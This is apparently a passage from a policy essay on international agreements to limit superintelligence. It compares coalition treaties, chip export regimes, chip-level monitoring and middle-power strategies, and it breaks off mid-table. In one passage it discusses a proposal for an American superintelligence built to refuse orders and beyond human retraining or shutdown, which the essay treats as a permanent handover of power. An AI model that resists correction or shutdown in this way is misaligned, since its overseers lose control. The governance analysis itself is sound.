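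A simple inequality makes the weak point of this prediction easier to see. Suppose a superpower puts its chance of a successful race at *p*. It values success at *V*, expects to lose *L* if it fails, and would pay *C* in sanctions for continuing. If joining the coalition counts as zero, the superpower keeps racing as long as

*pV* > (1 − *p*)*L* + *C*.

A larger coalition raises *C*, and the prediction relies on the sharp rise that comes when the rival superpower joins. But *p* may rise too, because the only serious competitor has stopped. Suppose *V* and *L* are both 100. A superpower with a 60% chance of success would give up if sanctions cost it more than 20. If its rival's withdrawal raised that chance to 80%, sanctions would have to cost it more than 60.

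How much *p* rises depends on what the superpower fears. A government that mostly fears losing the race would become more confident when its rival withdrew. It would not if it mostly feared losing control of its own AI, because superintelligence built without a competitor can still kill everyone. The government would have more time to be careful, but *p* might still be low. The turning point is therefore much more likely if leaders in Washington and Beijing already believe that superintelligence is dangerous to whoever builds it.

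*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also uses game theory to question whether a pause must go against a state's interest. It cites polls in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. It also reports a counterexample from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank: the head of the Chinese company Alibaba announced a path to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment.

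### If a superpower thinks superintelligence is close

Amadori and colleagues acknowledge that the plan depends on timing. Diplomatic and economic pressure might be enough if the coalition formed early, but a superpower that believed superintelligence was within reach might accept even complete isolation, because it would expect a permanent victory to follow temporary losses. A reader made this objection in the paper's online discussion, arguing that American or Chinese leaders who expected superintelligence in two to five years would bear enormous economic costs for a chance at a decisive advantage.

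Amadori replied that the concern was reasonable and that the treaty includes the right of self-defence and other extreme measures for this reason. He would be surprised if a coalition formed so quickly that it never had to use any of its penalties. In a worse case, he thought severe economic measures could slow the superpowers' programmes while middle powers prepared a more serious military deterrent, which he thought had a good chance of working.

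The last part of this reply is hard to reconcile with the earlier paper, which called nuclear deterrence in this situation "exceedingly shaky". Agreed red lines would make a threat clearer, and sanctions would come before it. But at the final step, some member would have to credibly threaten a nuclear-armed superpower. Amadori doesn't say which members would do so, what they would attack or how they would survive the response.

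Sanctions may also gain less time than he hopes. An embargo on chips mainly stops a country from adding to its stock, and the United States already has so much of the world's AI compute that it would still have far more than anyone else without any new deliveries. The embargo would hurt a project that needed several more generations of hardware more than one that expected to finish on the chips it had. If the objection is right about leaders' expectations, the coalition has to form years before superintelligence looks close, when most governments have the least reason to pay for it.

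### Pressure on one member at a time

The same reader pointed out that Washington could threaten or reward members separately until leaving looked attractive, instead of fighting the whole coalition, and that China has its own methods. Amadori called this a good point and said the first version didn't address it for lack of time. He suggested very heavy penalties for countries that break away.

Such penalties would discourage members from leaving, but also countries from joining. They would be credible only while most other members stayed, and they would not apply until the treaty took effect. In the eight-country group in the table, losing India, Germany, Japan, Britain or France would bring the total back below 20% of world GDP. Washington could block the treaty by persuading any one of those five not to sign.

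Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, considers this problem fatal. He praises the proposal for being honest about how much pressure it would take to change American policy. But he describes it as an all-in strategy "with no off-ramps and great rewards for defection", and he doubts that countries with such different politics could agree to it. He also thinks these governments have no money or attention to spare for a global mission. The lack of an exit matters most to a government that isn't sure about the danger, because it would immediately risk its relations with Washington for a benefit it might never see.

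Amadori ultimately relies on conviction to keep the coalition together. He argues that a government would be difficult to bribe if it thought the best possible result of an American victory was the end of its own state, while governments with more superficial motives might give way. This is plausible, but it means that the coalition needs members who share a particular view of AI. Many experts hold a different view, which Amadori and colleagues call the replacement doctrine. They expect AI to take over much of people's work without giving one country overwhelming military power or endangering humanity. A government that held this view would see little reason to join. Even one that feared for its sovereignty might prefer to build up its own weapons, because a coalition with binding duties would also limit its freedom.

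### Who supports the idea

Interest in cooperation among middle powers is growing, but little of it is about stopping superintelligence. At Davos, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, called on middle powers to band together and create new rules and institutions. Brookings' *Indo-Pacific perspectives on the prospect of a US-China G2* reports that Australia welcomed the speech, partly because allies see so little of US dealings with China. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) finds that more middle powers now see a need to cooperate on AI and urges Britain to help.

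Support for a ban comes mainly from legislators. By June 2026, more than 150 in Britain and Canada had warned of an extinction-level threat and called for binding limits, according to Miotti. In September, more than 70 British MPs and peers asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to back MP Alex Sobel's bill against superintelligence. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Britain is a natural candidate to lead a middle-power coalition, so its position suggests the idea is far from adoption. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) says Britain should use its G20 presidency to seek global safeguards, but argues that it needs the United States and China on board.

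Some of the people who wrote the proposal now also see a larger role for the United States. In June, Miotti asked it to ban superintelligence at home and work with other countries on a treaty. He suggested using export controls, sanctions and intelligence cooperation against outsiders, but left out the total isolation and the claim of self-defence. Alfour has written that it is almost inconceivable at present for a single country to take the lead alone. Amadori still recommends the coalition as one route to a ban, but he also describes a gentler sequence in which other countries start the push and the United States later takes over the negotiations. Middle powers would find that easier to join because they would not have to threaten the United States, but it would work only if the United States chose to take part.

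## The view that access to chips should be the price of membership

Other proposals would use access to AI chips to attract members, whereas a middle-power coalition would have to threaten the United States and China to get its way. Many countries want these chips, but only a few can make them. If those few sold chips only to countries that accept safeguards (declarations, inspections and monitoring that show a facility is following the rules), every government that wanted to buy would have a reason to join. The founding countries could begin before the United States and China agreed on anything, but they would need the United States because American companies design most of the chips.

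These proposals are also much less restrictive than a halt. Members could keep training very large models as long as regulators had checked them. Governments would find that easier to accept, but most of the danger that worries MIRI would remain.

### The Secure Chips Agreement

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), the Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield models his plan on the nuclear system, in which NPT members may not export nuclear material to states that fail to comply with IAEA safeguards. His "Secure Chips Agreement" would apply the same rule to state-of-the-art AI chips. An International AI Agency would write the safeguards and monitor compliance.

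Belfield thinks the agreement needs the active participation of only five supplier countries: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies, whereas each item controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates nuclear export rules, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. He adds that the rules would affect few products, since AI chips are less than 1% of all chips made with the most advanced processes. That figure is a share of the number of chips. Because AI chips are large, their share of factory output is closer to Epoch AI's estimate of 11% of advanced wafers.

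The agreement would develop in four phases. In the first, each state-of-the-art chip would get a unique identifier, and companies would report every transfer to a registry that tracks the chip from factory to destruction. Belfield would start with reports from as few as six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Only the American and Taiwanese governments would have to order their companies to report, and buyers would have to accept little more than having their purchases recorded. The list is already too short because it omits Oracle, which is also one of the largest owners of AI compute.

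The second phase adds a chain of custody, a record of who is responsible for each chip at any time. If a chip disappears, its last recorded holder must account for it, so every company has a reason to check its customers. Auditors also visit randomly chosen sites, from fabs to data centres. Belfield thinks random checks would probably be enough, because a large training run needs a great many chips. If the registry lists a million chips and smugglers have taken 10,000, auditors who look for 500 chips at random have a better than 99% chance of finding at least one missing. If smugglers have taken only 100, the chance is about 5%.

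Auditing would require more than the five suppliers, because auditors would also need permission from the countries where factories build the chips into servers.

In the third phase, the suppliers build security features into new chips. One feature checks a chip's location by sending it a coded challenge and timing the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a chip were 8,000 kilometres farther away than its owner claims, its reply would arrive about 80 milliseconds late. Belfield expects a delay of a few microseconds for a chip diverted from Europe to China, which is thousands of times too short. Other features could prevent chips from forming a large cluster, or shut down a chip if its licence isn't renewed. Buyers would give up much more in this phase, because a licensing authority abroad could switch off their data centres. But some countries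 might gain, because suppliers that would not sell them ordinary chips could sell them chips with limited networking.

Access to chips depends on membership only from the fourth phase, when the suppliers stop selling large quantities to any country that does not take part in the agency. If an excluded country later complies, the suppliers can reassess it. The United States and Taiwan could withhold most finished chips by themselves. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea matter because an excluded country could try to make its own chips with Dutch machines, Japanese materials and Korean memory.

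Belfield argues that stockpiling would not help an excluded country for long, because new chips soon make old ones uncompetitive. This is true for a country that wants to keep up with the leaders, but a country that only wants to reach a fixed level of AI capability could keep using its old chips.

### What a buyer country accepts

By the fourth phase, a country buying chips would need national rules for its most advanced AI developers. These developers would have to notify the government before any training run above about 10^26 FLOP, and might eventually need its approval. They would have to protect their models from theft, and independent testers would examine each model before release. Data centres would report how customers used their chips.

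The international agency would at first check compliance by comparing published documents with what companies did. It would later add remote monitoring, and then visits to the largest data centres. To protect trade secrets, inspectors might examine only randomly chosen chips for signs of tampering.

Belfield's 10^26 threshold is a hundred times MIRI's ceiling, and he expects it to rise. Crossing it would bring closer supervision, whereas MIRI's proposal forbids any crossing of its ceiling. The agency he proposes would also promote AI by helping countries with skills and computing infrastructure.

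Belfield expects the institutions to take years or decades to build, and notes that the IAEA took thirteen years after its founding to agree on its model inspection rules. The suppliers could start the registry without the agency, but they could not fairly refuse chips to a country for breaking safeguards until someone had written the safeguards and could judge compliance.

### Certifying whole countries

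The idea of judging countries and restricting trade with those that fail comes from *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023). A month earlier, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) had described bodies that monitor how well countries regulate an industry, and noted that future rules might limit access to powerful AI where governance was inadequate. Trager and colleagues developed these elements into a full trade system, which they call jurisdictional certification.

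Supporters of this view use aviation as their main example. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well each government supervises its airlines and publishes the results. If the American regulator finds a country's supervision below the international standard, it can ban that country's airlines from the United States. China and the European Union have similar rules. A government therefore has a strong reason to fix its supervision, even though the UN agency doesn't punish anyone.

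An International AI Organization would audit governments in the same way. Each country would license data centres with more than about 1,000 suitable chips, AI models trained with more than, for example, 10^24 FLOP, and the firms that train those models. A licensed data centre could not rent computing power to an unlicensed firm. National regulators would deal with the companies, so international staff would see fewer trade secrets. A small country without a capable regulator could ask the organisation to monitor its firms, but would impose any penalties itself.

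Certified countries would refuse to sell chips and other AI inputs to uncertified ones, and would refuse to buy products whose supply chains include AI from those countries. The second restriction would give influence to countries that make no chips. India, for instance, has no EUV machines to withhold, but it could keep such products out of its large market. Enforcement would be difficult because a customs officer cannot tell which AI model helped to design a car. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods and that export controls would have to develop further.

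In the strictest version, a country must adopt these trade restrictions to get its own certificate. Governments usually hesitate to punish one another because each would prefer that someone else bear the burden. Under this rule, a country that didn't impose the restrictions would lose its certificate, so enforcement would be the default. But Trager and colleagues warn that if one important market left, other countries might leave too.

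Certification would cover only civilian AI. A government could regulate all its companies well and keep its certificate while training a dangerous model in a military laboratory. Trager and colleagues chose this limit because they expected arms control to move slowly and because private companies were building the leading systems. An agreement that has to account for every large cluster could not exempt non-civilian ones.

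Later writers have borrowed the idea but not the whole design. Belfield calls it the closest proposal to his own agency, which would inspect firms and data centres as well as judge governments. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, present it as one way to attract members and compare it with the European Union's AI Act, which keeps non-compliant AI systems out of the European market. They think a similar agreement that included the United States and China could strongly encourage other states to sign. The comparison holds only for import limits, since the AI Act applies to AI systems regardless of their country of origin and does not restrict chip sales. MIRI's draft and the middle-power treaty contain similar import limits.

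Trager and colleagues hoped governments could agree on the structure within six months of a global summit. No certifying organisation exists more than three years after they wrote.

### Building the checks into the chips

Certifiers and inspectors depend heavily on what governments and companies tell them. In *Part III* of a study for ARIA, a British government research agency, Aarne and Petrie (2025) examine whether chips could supply some of the evidence. Their "flexible hardware-enabled guarantee" is an extra processor that monitors an AI chip from inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. It could prove, for example, that a training run had stayed below a limit, without revealing the model or its data.

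The founders would ideally include every state that can produce AI chips, including China as well as Belfield's suppliers, because any producer outside the agreement could keep selling ordinary chips. These states would have to agree on a trusted design, which chips need it and how to oversee production. They would also have to count the ordinary chips already in use and perhaps recall some to add the extra processor.

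Aarne and Petrie describe two kinds of agreement. Under the simpler one, chip owners can run whatever they like, but members expect regular proof of compliance and retaliate if it stops. Under the other, the chips are built to block forbidden work, and their rules can be changed only when all members, or a large majority, have signed the change cryptographically. No government could leave overnight, because its existing chips would still enforce the rules. It would first have to produce chips without these restrictions, which would give the others time to react. If every member's signature were required, even a country that only imports chips could block a change, unlike the ordinary members in MIRI's design.

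Importing states could check some of this for themselves. Aarne and Petrie want the production safeguards to be public and favour an openly published design, so that any country's experts could look for flaws. Independent researchers could also obtain randomly chosen devices and try to break into them.

Before shipment, inspectors would examine perhaps one finished device in a thousand in great detail. If they sample a share *p* of all devices and a saboteur has altered *n* of them, the chance of selecting at least one altered device is

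1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If each device had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being selected, inspectors would have a 63% chance of selecting at least one of 1,000 altered devices, but only about a 10% chance if 100 were altered. Sampling would therefore be good at exposing a large secret programme but poor protection against theft, because a thief might need only one compromised device to copy a powerful model.

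An importing country would still have to rely on others to oversee the factories. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two rival blocs could each supply a processor for a device that would lock if the processors' outputs differed. A third country could then trust the device without trusting either bloc, provided the two did not collude. This would reassure a government worried about American or Chinese spying more than one worried that the two countries would make a deal at its expense.

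Importers might also use the guarantees to get chips they cannot buy today. The United States restricts sales to some countries because it fears the chips will end up in China. A buyer that could prove where its chips were and how it was using them would have a better case for a licence. But the guarantees could not reveal a secret data centre full of ordinary chips, or whether someone intended to use a permitted calculation to cause harm.

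The main difficulty is that the necessary hardware is not ready. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) assessed twenty ways to monitor or control AI hardware and found that the ones a treaty would need most are the least developed. For example, counters that reliably measure how much computing a chip does might take between 18 months and four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread. If development had started in April, when Ansari published the assessment, the counters would become widespread between late 2031 and 2034. Ansari also warns that chipmaking may become less concentrated over a similar period, which would make the counters harder to require. The registry and audits in Belfield's first two phases need no new security hardware, so they could begin much sooner.

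### The three designs compared

| | Secure Chips Agreement | Jurisdictional certification | Hardware-enabled guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who founds the group | The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea | A group of like-minded states, whether or not they make chips | Ideally every state that can produce AI chips, including China |
| What members withhold from outsiders | Large quantities of state-of-the-art AI chips, and the equipment to make them | AI chips and other inputs; access to members' markets for products that rely on uncertified AI | Nothing automatically, though members could add limits on chips and advanced models |
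| What a new member must show | National rules for advanced AI, tracking of its chips and compliance with the agency's safeguards | Laws that meet the standards and the ability to enforce them; in the strict version, its own trade restrictions | Evidence from its chips that it follows the rules, and registers that inspectors can check |
| Who judges | An international agency; supplier governments then decide on exports | An international organisation; each member then applies its own trade laws | The chips, for rules they can check; an international body and the other members for the rest |

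### Whether the suppliers would be a cartel

Unlike a commercial cartel, which limits supply to raise prices, these groups would limit sales for safety. An excluded country might still see little difference, since a few governments would decide who could buy a product that made their own companies rich. Belfield expects critics to call the agreement unfair and arrogant, as they have the NPT, and thinks the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia might resent it. He also accepts that exclusion encourages smuggling, methods that need fewer chips, and attempts to build a domestic supply. Trager and colleagues similarly argue that small clubs of aligned countries can move quickly but have less legitimacy with the countries they leave out.

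Supporters usually reply that the terms are open to all, so an excluded country can join by accepting the safeguards. That would distinguish the group from an ordinary cartel, but only if any country could apply, get a fair judgement and then receive chips. The proposals don't fully meet these conditions.

China is the most obvious difficulty. Belfield defends the agreement partly because, unlike current export controls, it would offer China a way to regain access to chips. But he thinks the agency that judges compliance would more likely consist of American allies, without China. The offer would then be of little use to China unless the agency agreed to assess non-members.

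A country could change its laws, admit auditors and pass the assessment, but still not get an export licence. Trager and colleagues expect certification to be necessary for buying restricted technology but not sufficient, because export decisions also depend on other considerations. Even with a licence, a country might have to wait for chips while high-bandwidth memory remains scarce. Suppliers could make the offer more credible by promising licences to every country that passed and reserving part of their output for new members.

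Buyers would also want to know whether the suppliers followed the same rules. One of Belfield's starting points was an American executive order that required developers to report large training runs, but the United States revoked it in January 2025, as Ansari notes. If the United States, the largest supplier, dropped rules it demanded of others, it is hard to imagine Taiwan refusing to make its chips.

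The claim that exclusion would push countries to build their own supply is weaker. Belfield replies that existing export controls already create this incentive, that smuggling is relatively small, and that Chinese self-sufficiency is years if not decades away. Epoch AI's estimates suggest that he underestimated smuggling. His view of Chinese production has held up better, since Huawei still produces far less AI compute than Nvidia. China is already trying to replace foreign chips, so the agreement would add little to its incentive to do so. A believable offer of access might even reduce that incentive, although a government that has lost its supply once would probably keep building its own in case it lost access again.

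Countries that can buy chips freely today would have a new grievance, but few could build an advanced chip industry, so they would be more likely to turn to China once Huawei had chips to spare. A Chinese supplier outside the agreement would have no reason to ask about safeguards, and each country the suppliers' group turned away would be a potential customer. The group can therefore leave China out for only a limited time.

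## The view that these countries do better outside such an agreement

A government can believe that advanced AI is dangerous and still reject a compute agreement or put off joining one. A country that waits for the United States and China to accept limits loses time it could use to strengthen its own position. People who argue this way rarely oppose agreements on principle, but most think a good one is unlikely soon. They disagree about what a middle power should do in the meantime. It could offer its support in return for American guarantees, specialise in something the superpowers need, build AI jointly with other middle powers, or mediate between the United States and China.

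Much of the recent writing responds to the American restrictions on Anthropic's models in June 2026. Leicht (2026) points out in *The Moonshot* that Washington acted for reasons of domestic cybersecurity and did not seriously consider the effect on its allies. Washington lifted the controls on 30 June, but the Commerce Department can still withdraw access, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

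### Trading support for guarantees

Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought expects American companies to build superintelligence first, after which the American economy might produce 99% of the world's output. In *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced during the intelligence explosion?*, he argues that the United States needs democracies with influence over AI, such as Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, to beat China. He says they should help it and insist in return that their companies get the best models on the same terms as American companies, and that their armed forces get comparable access.

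This looks like the Vassal's Wager, except that Davidson does not rely on American goodwill. He wants middle powers to make themselves hard to cut off. They could host data centres for AI companies in return for guaranteed access, use AI so widely that losing their business would hurt the companies, and buy large stakes when the companies list their shares. If the United States still refused access, they would threaten to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead. Later they might demand a way to destroy American data centres if the United States broke the bargain. Davidson admits that few politicians today would consider threatening to sell to China.

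Access to AI might be enough to keep these countries prosperous. AI creates value when combined with factories, workers, suppliers and trusted brands, most of which are outside the United States. If AI companies kept only a small share of the gains, as the makers of general-purpose technologies often do, much of the rest would go to other countries.

If the United States pulled far ahead anyway, Davidson thinks middle powers should first demand a pause or slowdown. He expects that Washington might refuse and that any pause would be temporary, so he thinks they should also demand that American superintelligence be built to refuse any order to attack them or interfere with their sovereignty. The United States could still grow rich under this guarantee, but it would bind only if Americans could not retrain the system, replace it or switch it off. That would mean permanently handing military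 and political power to an AI. Davidson compares checking such a guarantee to predicting the winner of a civil war. Chip registers and inspections are much easier to check, and a middle power strong enough to extract the guarantee could probably get those too.

In *Tom Davidson's Shortform*, Davidson puts the chance of an AI takeover above 10%, but his plan treats American dominance as the main problem. He says a pause would have very large downsides if the risk of losing control is low. By the same reasoning, a higher risk would strengthen the case for an agreement. One reply to Davidson was that middle powers would do better, for themselves and the world, to fight for a long ban. Another was that playing the superpowers against each other could end in chaos.

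The threat to turn to China is only partly credible. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* reports that Chinese models can do most of what Fable 5 does but are unlikely to match Mythos 5 soon. They might meet the needs of a country's businesses, but its cyber defences might lag.

### Specialising in what the superpowers need

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, long advised middle powers not to build leading models. He reasons that when intelligence becomes cheap, everything else that production requires becomes more valuable. In *A Roadmap For AI Middle Powers*, he therefore recommends that countries control a bottleneck, such as lithography in the Netherlands, robotics in South Korea and Japan, or industrial capacity in Germany. A country would buy just enough compute to run essential models at home. It would then trade its speciality for chips, access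 to models and military protection, and do so early, because the terms get worse as AI becomes more important.

The military part of the argument assumes that AI multiplies a country's existing strength. Suppose China had 150 units of industrial capacity and the United States had 100. The United States could match China only if American AI made each unit 50% more productive than Chinese AI did. If allies added 60 units, the United States would be ahead even if its AI were only as good as China's, so it would have a reason to keep them supplied. The argument fails if one AI system can bring victory by itself, as Amadori and colleagues expect. Leicht considers that less realistic, though he accepts that a wide enough gap would leave European countries sovereign in name only.

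Leicht described a more specific bargain in a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. A country would offer an AI company about a gigawatt of data-centre capacity within one to two years, and the company would promise it access to the same models at the same time as American customers. Leicht prefers contracts with companies because talks with Washington expand to include other subjects. After Britain signed a technology agreement with the United States, the Americans brought food safety standards into the negotiations. A company that relied on a data centre in Britain would have its own reason to lobby against restrictions on Britain. The bargain would cover only models on general sale. For restricted models, a country would also have to meet American security standards, including on its companies' ties to China. Leicht knew of no existing deal that guaranteed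 such access.

Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) describes four ways for countries to gain more control over AI. They can specialise, align with a superpower, share resources with other middle powers, or hedge among several suppliers, as Japan does. Chatham House recommends that countries that specialise concentrate investment in one or two niches and block foreign purchases of strategic firms. It regrets that Britain let Google buy the AI company DeepMind in 2014 for a little over $500 million. It takes no position on which forecast of advanced AI is most likely, so its advice doesn't depend on a particular level of danger. It is wary of superpowers' promises, and advises countries that align with one to put the terms in writing and keep a way out.

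Leicht rejects a pause in frontier training mainly because it would stop the American effort but let China's continue. The United States leads in frontier models, while China is concentrating on spreading AI through its economy and catching up in chipmaking. A fair deal would have to slow China's efforts too, and he doubts that China would agree to this or that anyone could verify that it had complied. He also expects that a political movement broad enough to win a pause at home would fall apart before it secured a treaty.

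The objection applies less to MIRI's draft, because its limits on chip production would cover Chinese plants too. But the draft would not slow the spread of AI through Chinese industry, so half of the imbalance would remain. Leicht is open to narrower limits. He sympathises with a ban on closed loops in which AI systems improve their successors too quickly for governments to monitor, and ChinaTalk's *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis* summarises him as thinking that a coordinated slowdown might work.

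### Building AI together

Specialisation still leaves a country dependent on models that someone else controls. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) argue that countries outside the two leaders must either depend on foreign AI or be weak without it. The group, which includes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and several Oxford researchers, proposes a partnership to train frontier models.

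Training suits such a partnership because it costs the same however many people use the model. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, a shorter statement of the case, compares training to writing a book and everyday use to printing copies. The blueprint projects that a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from about $500 million in 2025. Ten members could split the cost of the 2028 run at $660 million each, then pay separately for their own use.

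Abecassis and colleagues judge that existing, planned and readily achievable computing capacity, if pooled, is "likely" to be enough for frontier models in the next few years. They add that keeping up after that would probably take much more investment. They give no total in FLOP, but their chip counts allow a rough estimate. In October 2025 the G7 countries other than the United States had 79,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 231,000 in China and 1,079,000 in the United States. At 10^15 useful operations a second per chip, the rate used earlier for MIRI's limits, the G7 chips outside the United States would perform about 7 × 10^26 operations in 100 days, which is about 700 times MIRI's ceiling. Five planned European "gigafactories" with 100,000 chips each would perform more than 4 × 10^27 in the same time. Both totals assume that governments could link the sites and take them away from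 their current users.

The blueprint's expectations about staff are also optimistic. Of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That count includes people who emigrated to work for American companies, so it measures how many researchers the project might attract, and many of them would be expensive to hire.

Leicht estimates that a serious attempt to match the leading AI laboratories would cost roughly $500 billion over four years and need about 3 million of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and five to six gigawatts of data centres. The final training run is a small part of this, because a leading laboratory also needs compute for experiments and for the AI agents that write its code. He thinks a six-month delay would add at least $100 billion. In his view, a cheaper project that stayed some months behind the leaders would not solve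 the problem, because second-best models would not protect anyone if the United States withheld the best ones, and importing would cost less if it didn't. He prefers deals for access to US models, but would change his mind if the United States blocked them and governments were willing to pay for the alternative.

All of these plans depend on American chips. Leicht suggests the coalition threaten to withhold lithography machines and materials if the United States stopped selling them. He admits this is a risky use of the members' best leverage, because they could not also use it to obtain access or anything else.

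Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) sets a more modest goal, which it calls modular sovereignty. Middle powers would share large training runs, computing centres and testing, but each would keep control of its own applications. They would concentrate on hospitals, power grids, railways and defence, where buyers care who controls a system as well as what it costs. Public purchasing would provide much of the money. European Union authorities buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year, while the current gigafactory tender offers at most €10 billion of public funds. If governments promised a share of their purchases to one another's suppliers, those firms could borrow against the contracts.

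Progress has been slow. Abecassis and colleagues expected the gigafactories' chips by 2027, but Brookings now expects the first sites to open around mid-2028. Brookings would start with Noetra, a Japanese project to build AI for robots and industry. American export rules would still apply to Noetra's planned cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia chips.

Abecassis and colleagues consider human-level AI plausible in the near future and want the partnership to develop it responsibly, but the danger they stress most is that the superpowers will exploit other countries' dependence on them. Brookings shares this worry and gives little attention to catastrophic accidents. Neither group trusts American or Chinese assurances to survive a dispute. Both still want cooperation to continue, and Abecassis and colleagues expect jointly built models to give members more say over global AI rules. They would presumably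 prefer an agreement that the partnership's members had helped to write. Belfield's paper, which proposes the Secure Chips Agreement, also outlines an American-led allied AI project and explicitly plans agreements with adversaries as its last phase.

At that point, the partners would find MIRI's ceiling harder to accept than Belfield's safeguards. The safeguards would let them keep training large models under supervision, but the ceiling would require them to stop, perhaps just as several hundred billion dollars of spending began to produce results.

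### Mediating while delaying commitment

In *Brokerage in the Black Box*, Tran (2026), of the London School of Economics, argues that "technological swing states" can benefit from standing between the superpowers. These countries have real technical capacity and ties to both sides but cannot impose rules on anyone. Nobody can fully explain how a modern AI model reaches its answers, and companies and governments have reasons to keep their models secret, so trust depends on audits, certificates and documented procedures. A country that both sides trust to run them gains influence beyond its size.

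Committing early to one bloc is disruptive and risky, because a country has to adopt that bloc's standards and rearrange its supply chains, and may anger the other bloc. South Korea sent more than half of its chip exports to China in 2024 but relies on the United States for security. After the American export controls of 2022, South Korea obtained waivers that let Samsung and SK Hynix keep bringing American equipment into their Chinese factories. The waivers gave the companies time to adjust, but by mid-2025 Washington was signalling that it might revoke them.

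Singapore is less exposed because its strengths are in data centres, software and standards, where partnerships are easier to reverse. It works with each power on particular tasks and spreads its audit methods through Southeast Asia. India tries to change what governments negotiate about, and at the 2023 G20 summit in New Delhi it moved the discussion of AI towards development and inclusion.

Tran's three cases are weak evidence for a strategy. Tran presents them as a first exploration and does not claim the governments planned what they did. None involves certifying one superpower's computing for the other. The Korean waivers also show that a hedge can depend on continued permission from the country it is meant to guard against.

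Tran treats the danger of AI as a matter of disagreement among governments and sets no deadline for dealing with it. In Tran's argument, there is work for a mediator because the two superpowers cannot credibly verify each other's promises. A swing state would therefore have good reason to join an agreement that made it a certifier. It would gain less from MIRI's draft, under which the superpowers check each other directly. If the chips themselves provided proof of compliance, a mediator would have even less to do.

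### When waiting pays

Tran's case for delay can be written as a simple comparison. Suppose an agreement has a chance *q* of succeeding. A country that joins at once loses *K* if it fails, through wasted compliance costs and damaged relations. A country that waits until success is clear avoids that loss but gets worse terms, which cost it *D*. If its own decision doesn't affect the outcome, waiting is better when

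(1 − *q*)*K* > *qD*.

If *q* is 30%, *K* is 20 and *D* is 10, waiting avoids an expected loss of 14 and brings an expected loss of 3, so most governments would wait. Founders could make joining early more attractive by reserving seats or chips for early members, which raises *D*, or by making the first obligations small and reversible, which lowers *K*.

The comparison changes for a country that the agreement cannot do without. Suppose success is worth 100 to that country, and its joining raises the chance of success from 30% to 50%. Joining is then worth 50 − 10 = 40, while waiting is worth 0.3 × (100 − 10) = 27. Singapore can reasonably wait, but if the Netherlands or Taiwan does the same, there may be no agreement to join later. The calculation also holds only if an agreement remains possible later. Someone who expects superintelligence within a few years has much less reason to wait.

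### What each strategy does to later membership

A country's choices in the meantime will affect whether it wants to join afterwards.

| Strategy | What would make joining easier | What would create an interest against joining |
|---|---|---|
| Trade support for guarantees | Practice in demanding binding commitments; an existing demand for a slowdown | Stakes in AI companies; new sales to China if the bargain with Washington fails |
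| Specialise | Control of something the agreement needs | Contracts that pay the country in access to ever-newer models |
| Build together | Shared institutions; more weight in negotiations | Large training centres, public debt and staff whose purpose is to reach the frontier |
| Mediate | Skilled auditors whom both sides trust | Trade with countries that members might have to cut off |

Data centres are the largest of these interests. Leicht's estimates imply a cost of around $50 billion per gigawatt, and a government that had borrowed that much would resist rules that left the chips idle. A data centre that runs finished models for customers could keep working under a limit on training, although the promise of access to the next model would lose most of its value. A centre built to train frontier models would lose its main purpose if the limit were strict.

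Shareholdings could be just as awkward. Leicht opposes plans for the American government to take stakes in AI companies, because officials would then hesitate to pass any rule that might lower the share price. A middle power would face the same problem if it followed Davidson's advice and invested billions in those companies to secure access. Carrying out Davidson's threat to supply China could do more lasting damage, because the sellers could not easily take back chipmaking equipment they had delivered.

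Countries that specialise or mediate have more room to change course, particularly if their governments plan for it. A country that hosts data centres could include contract terms that allow inspectors to enter and the government to restrict training if the country joins an agreement. Companies would accept such terms more readily before construction than after.

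## How much leverage chip-making countries have

These strategies and the plans for an agreement all make assumptions about what a chip-making country can get for its cooperation. Belfield expects five supplier countries to set terms for every buyer, Davidson expects them to make deals with Washington, and MIRI expects them to go along once the two leaders have agreed. Governments have been bargaining over chipmaking equipment since 2018, so these assumptions can be compared with what happened.

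### How the Netherlands came to restrict ASML

The first dispute was about EUV machines. In 2018 the Dutch government licensed ASML to ship one to a Chinese customer, and the Trump administration tried to stop the delivery. Reuters reported in January 2020 that American officials first looked for a way to block it themselves. US rules covered a foreign machine only if American parts made up more than 25% of its value, and this machine was below that threshold, so the officials had to ask the Dutch to stop the shipment. They lobbied for months and gave Prime Minister Mark Rutte an intelligence report when he visited the White House in July 2019. The Dutch government then let ASML's licence lapse. Neither government announced any benefit to the Netherlands in return.

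The second dispute was about older "immersion" machines, which print with deep ultraviolet (DUV) light shone through water. They can produce chips as advanced as the 7-nanometre generation. *Challenges to Chokepoints* gives the fullest account and draws on interviews with senior former American and Dutch officials. The essay is by Dylan, who publishes under a first name and previously led policy work at the UK AI Security Institute.

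| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The United States restricts 11 types of its own chipmaking equipment and asks allies for equivalent rules |
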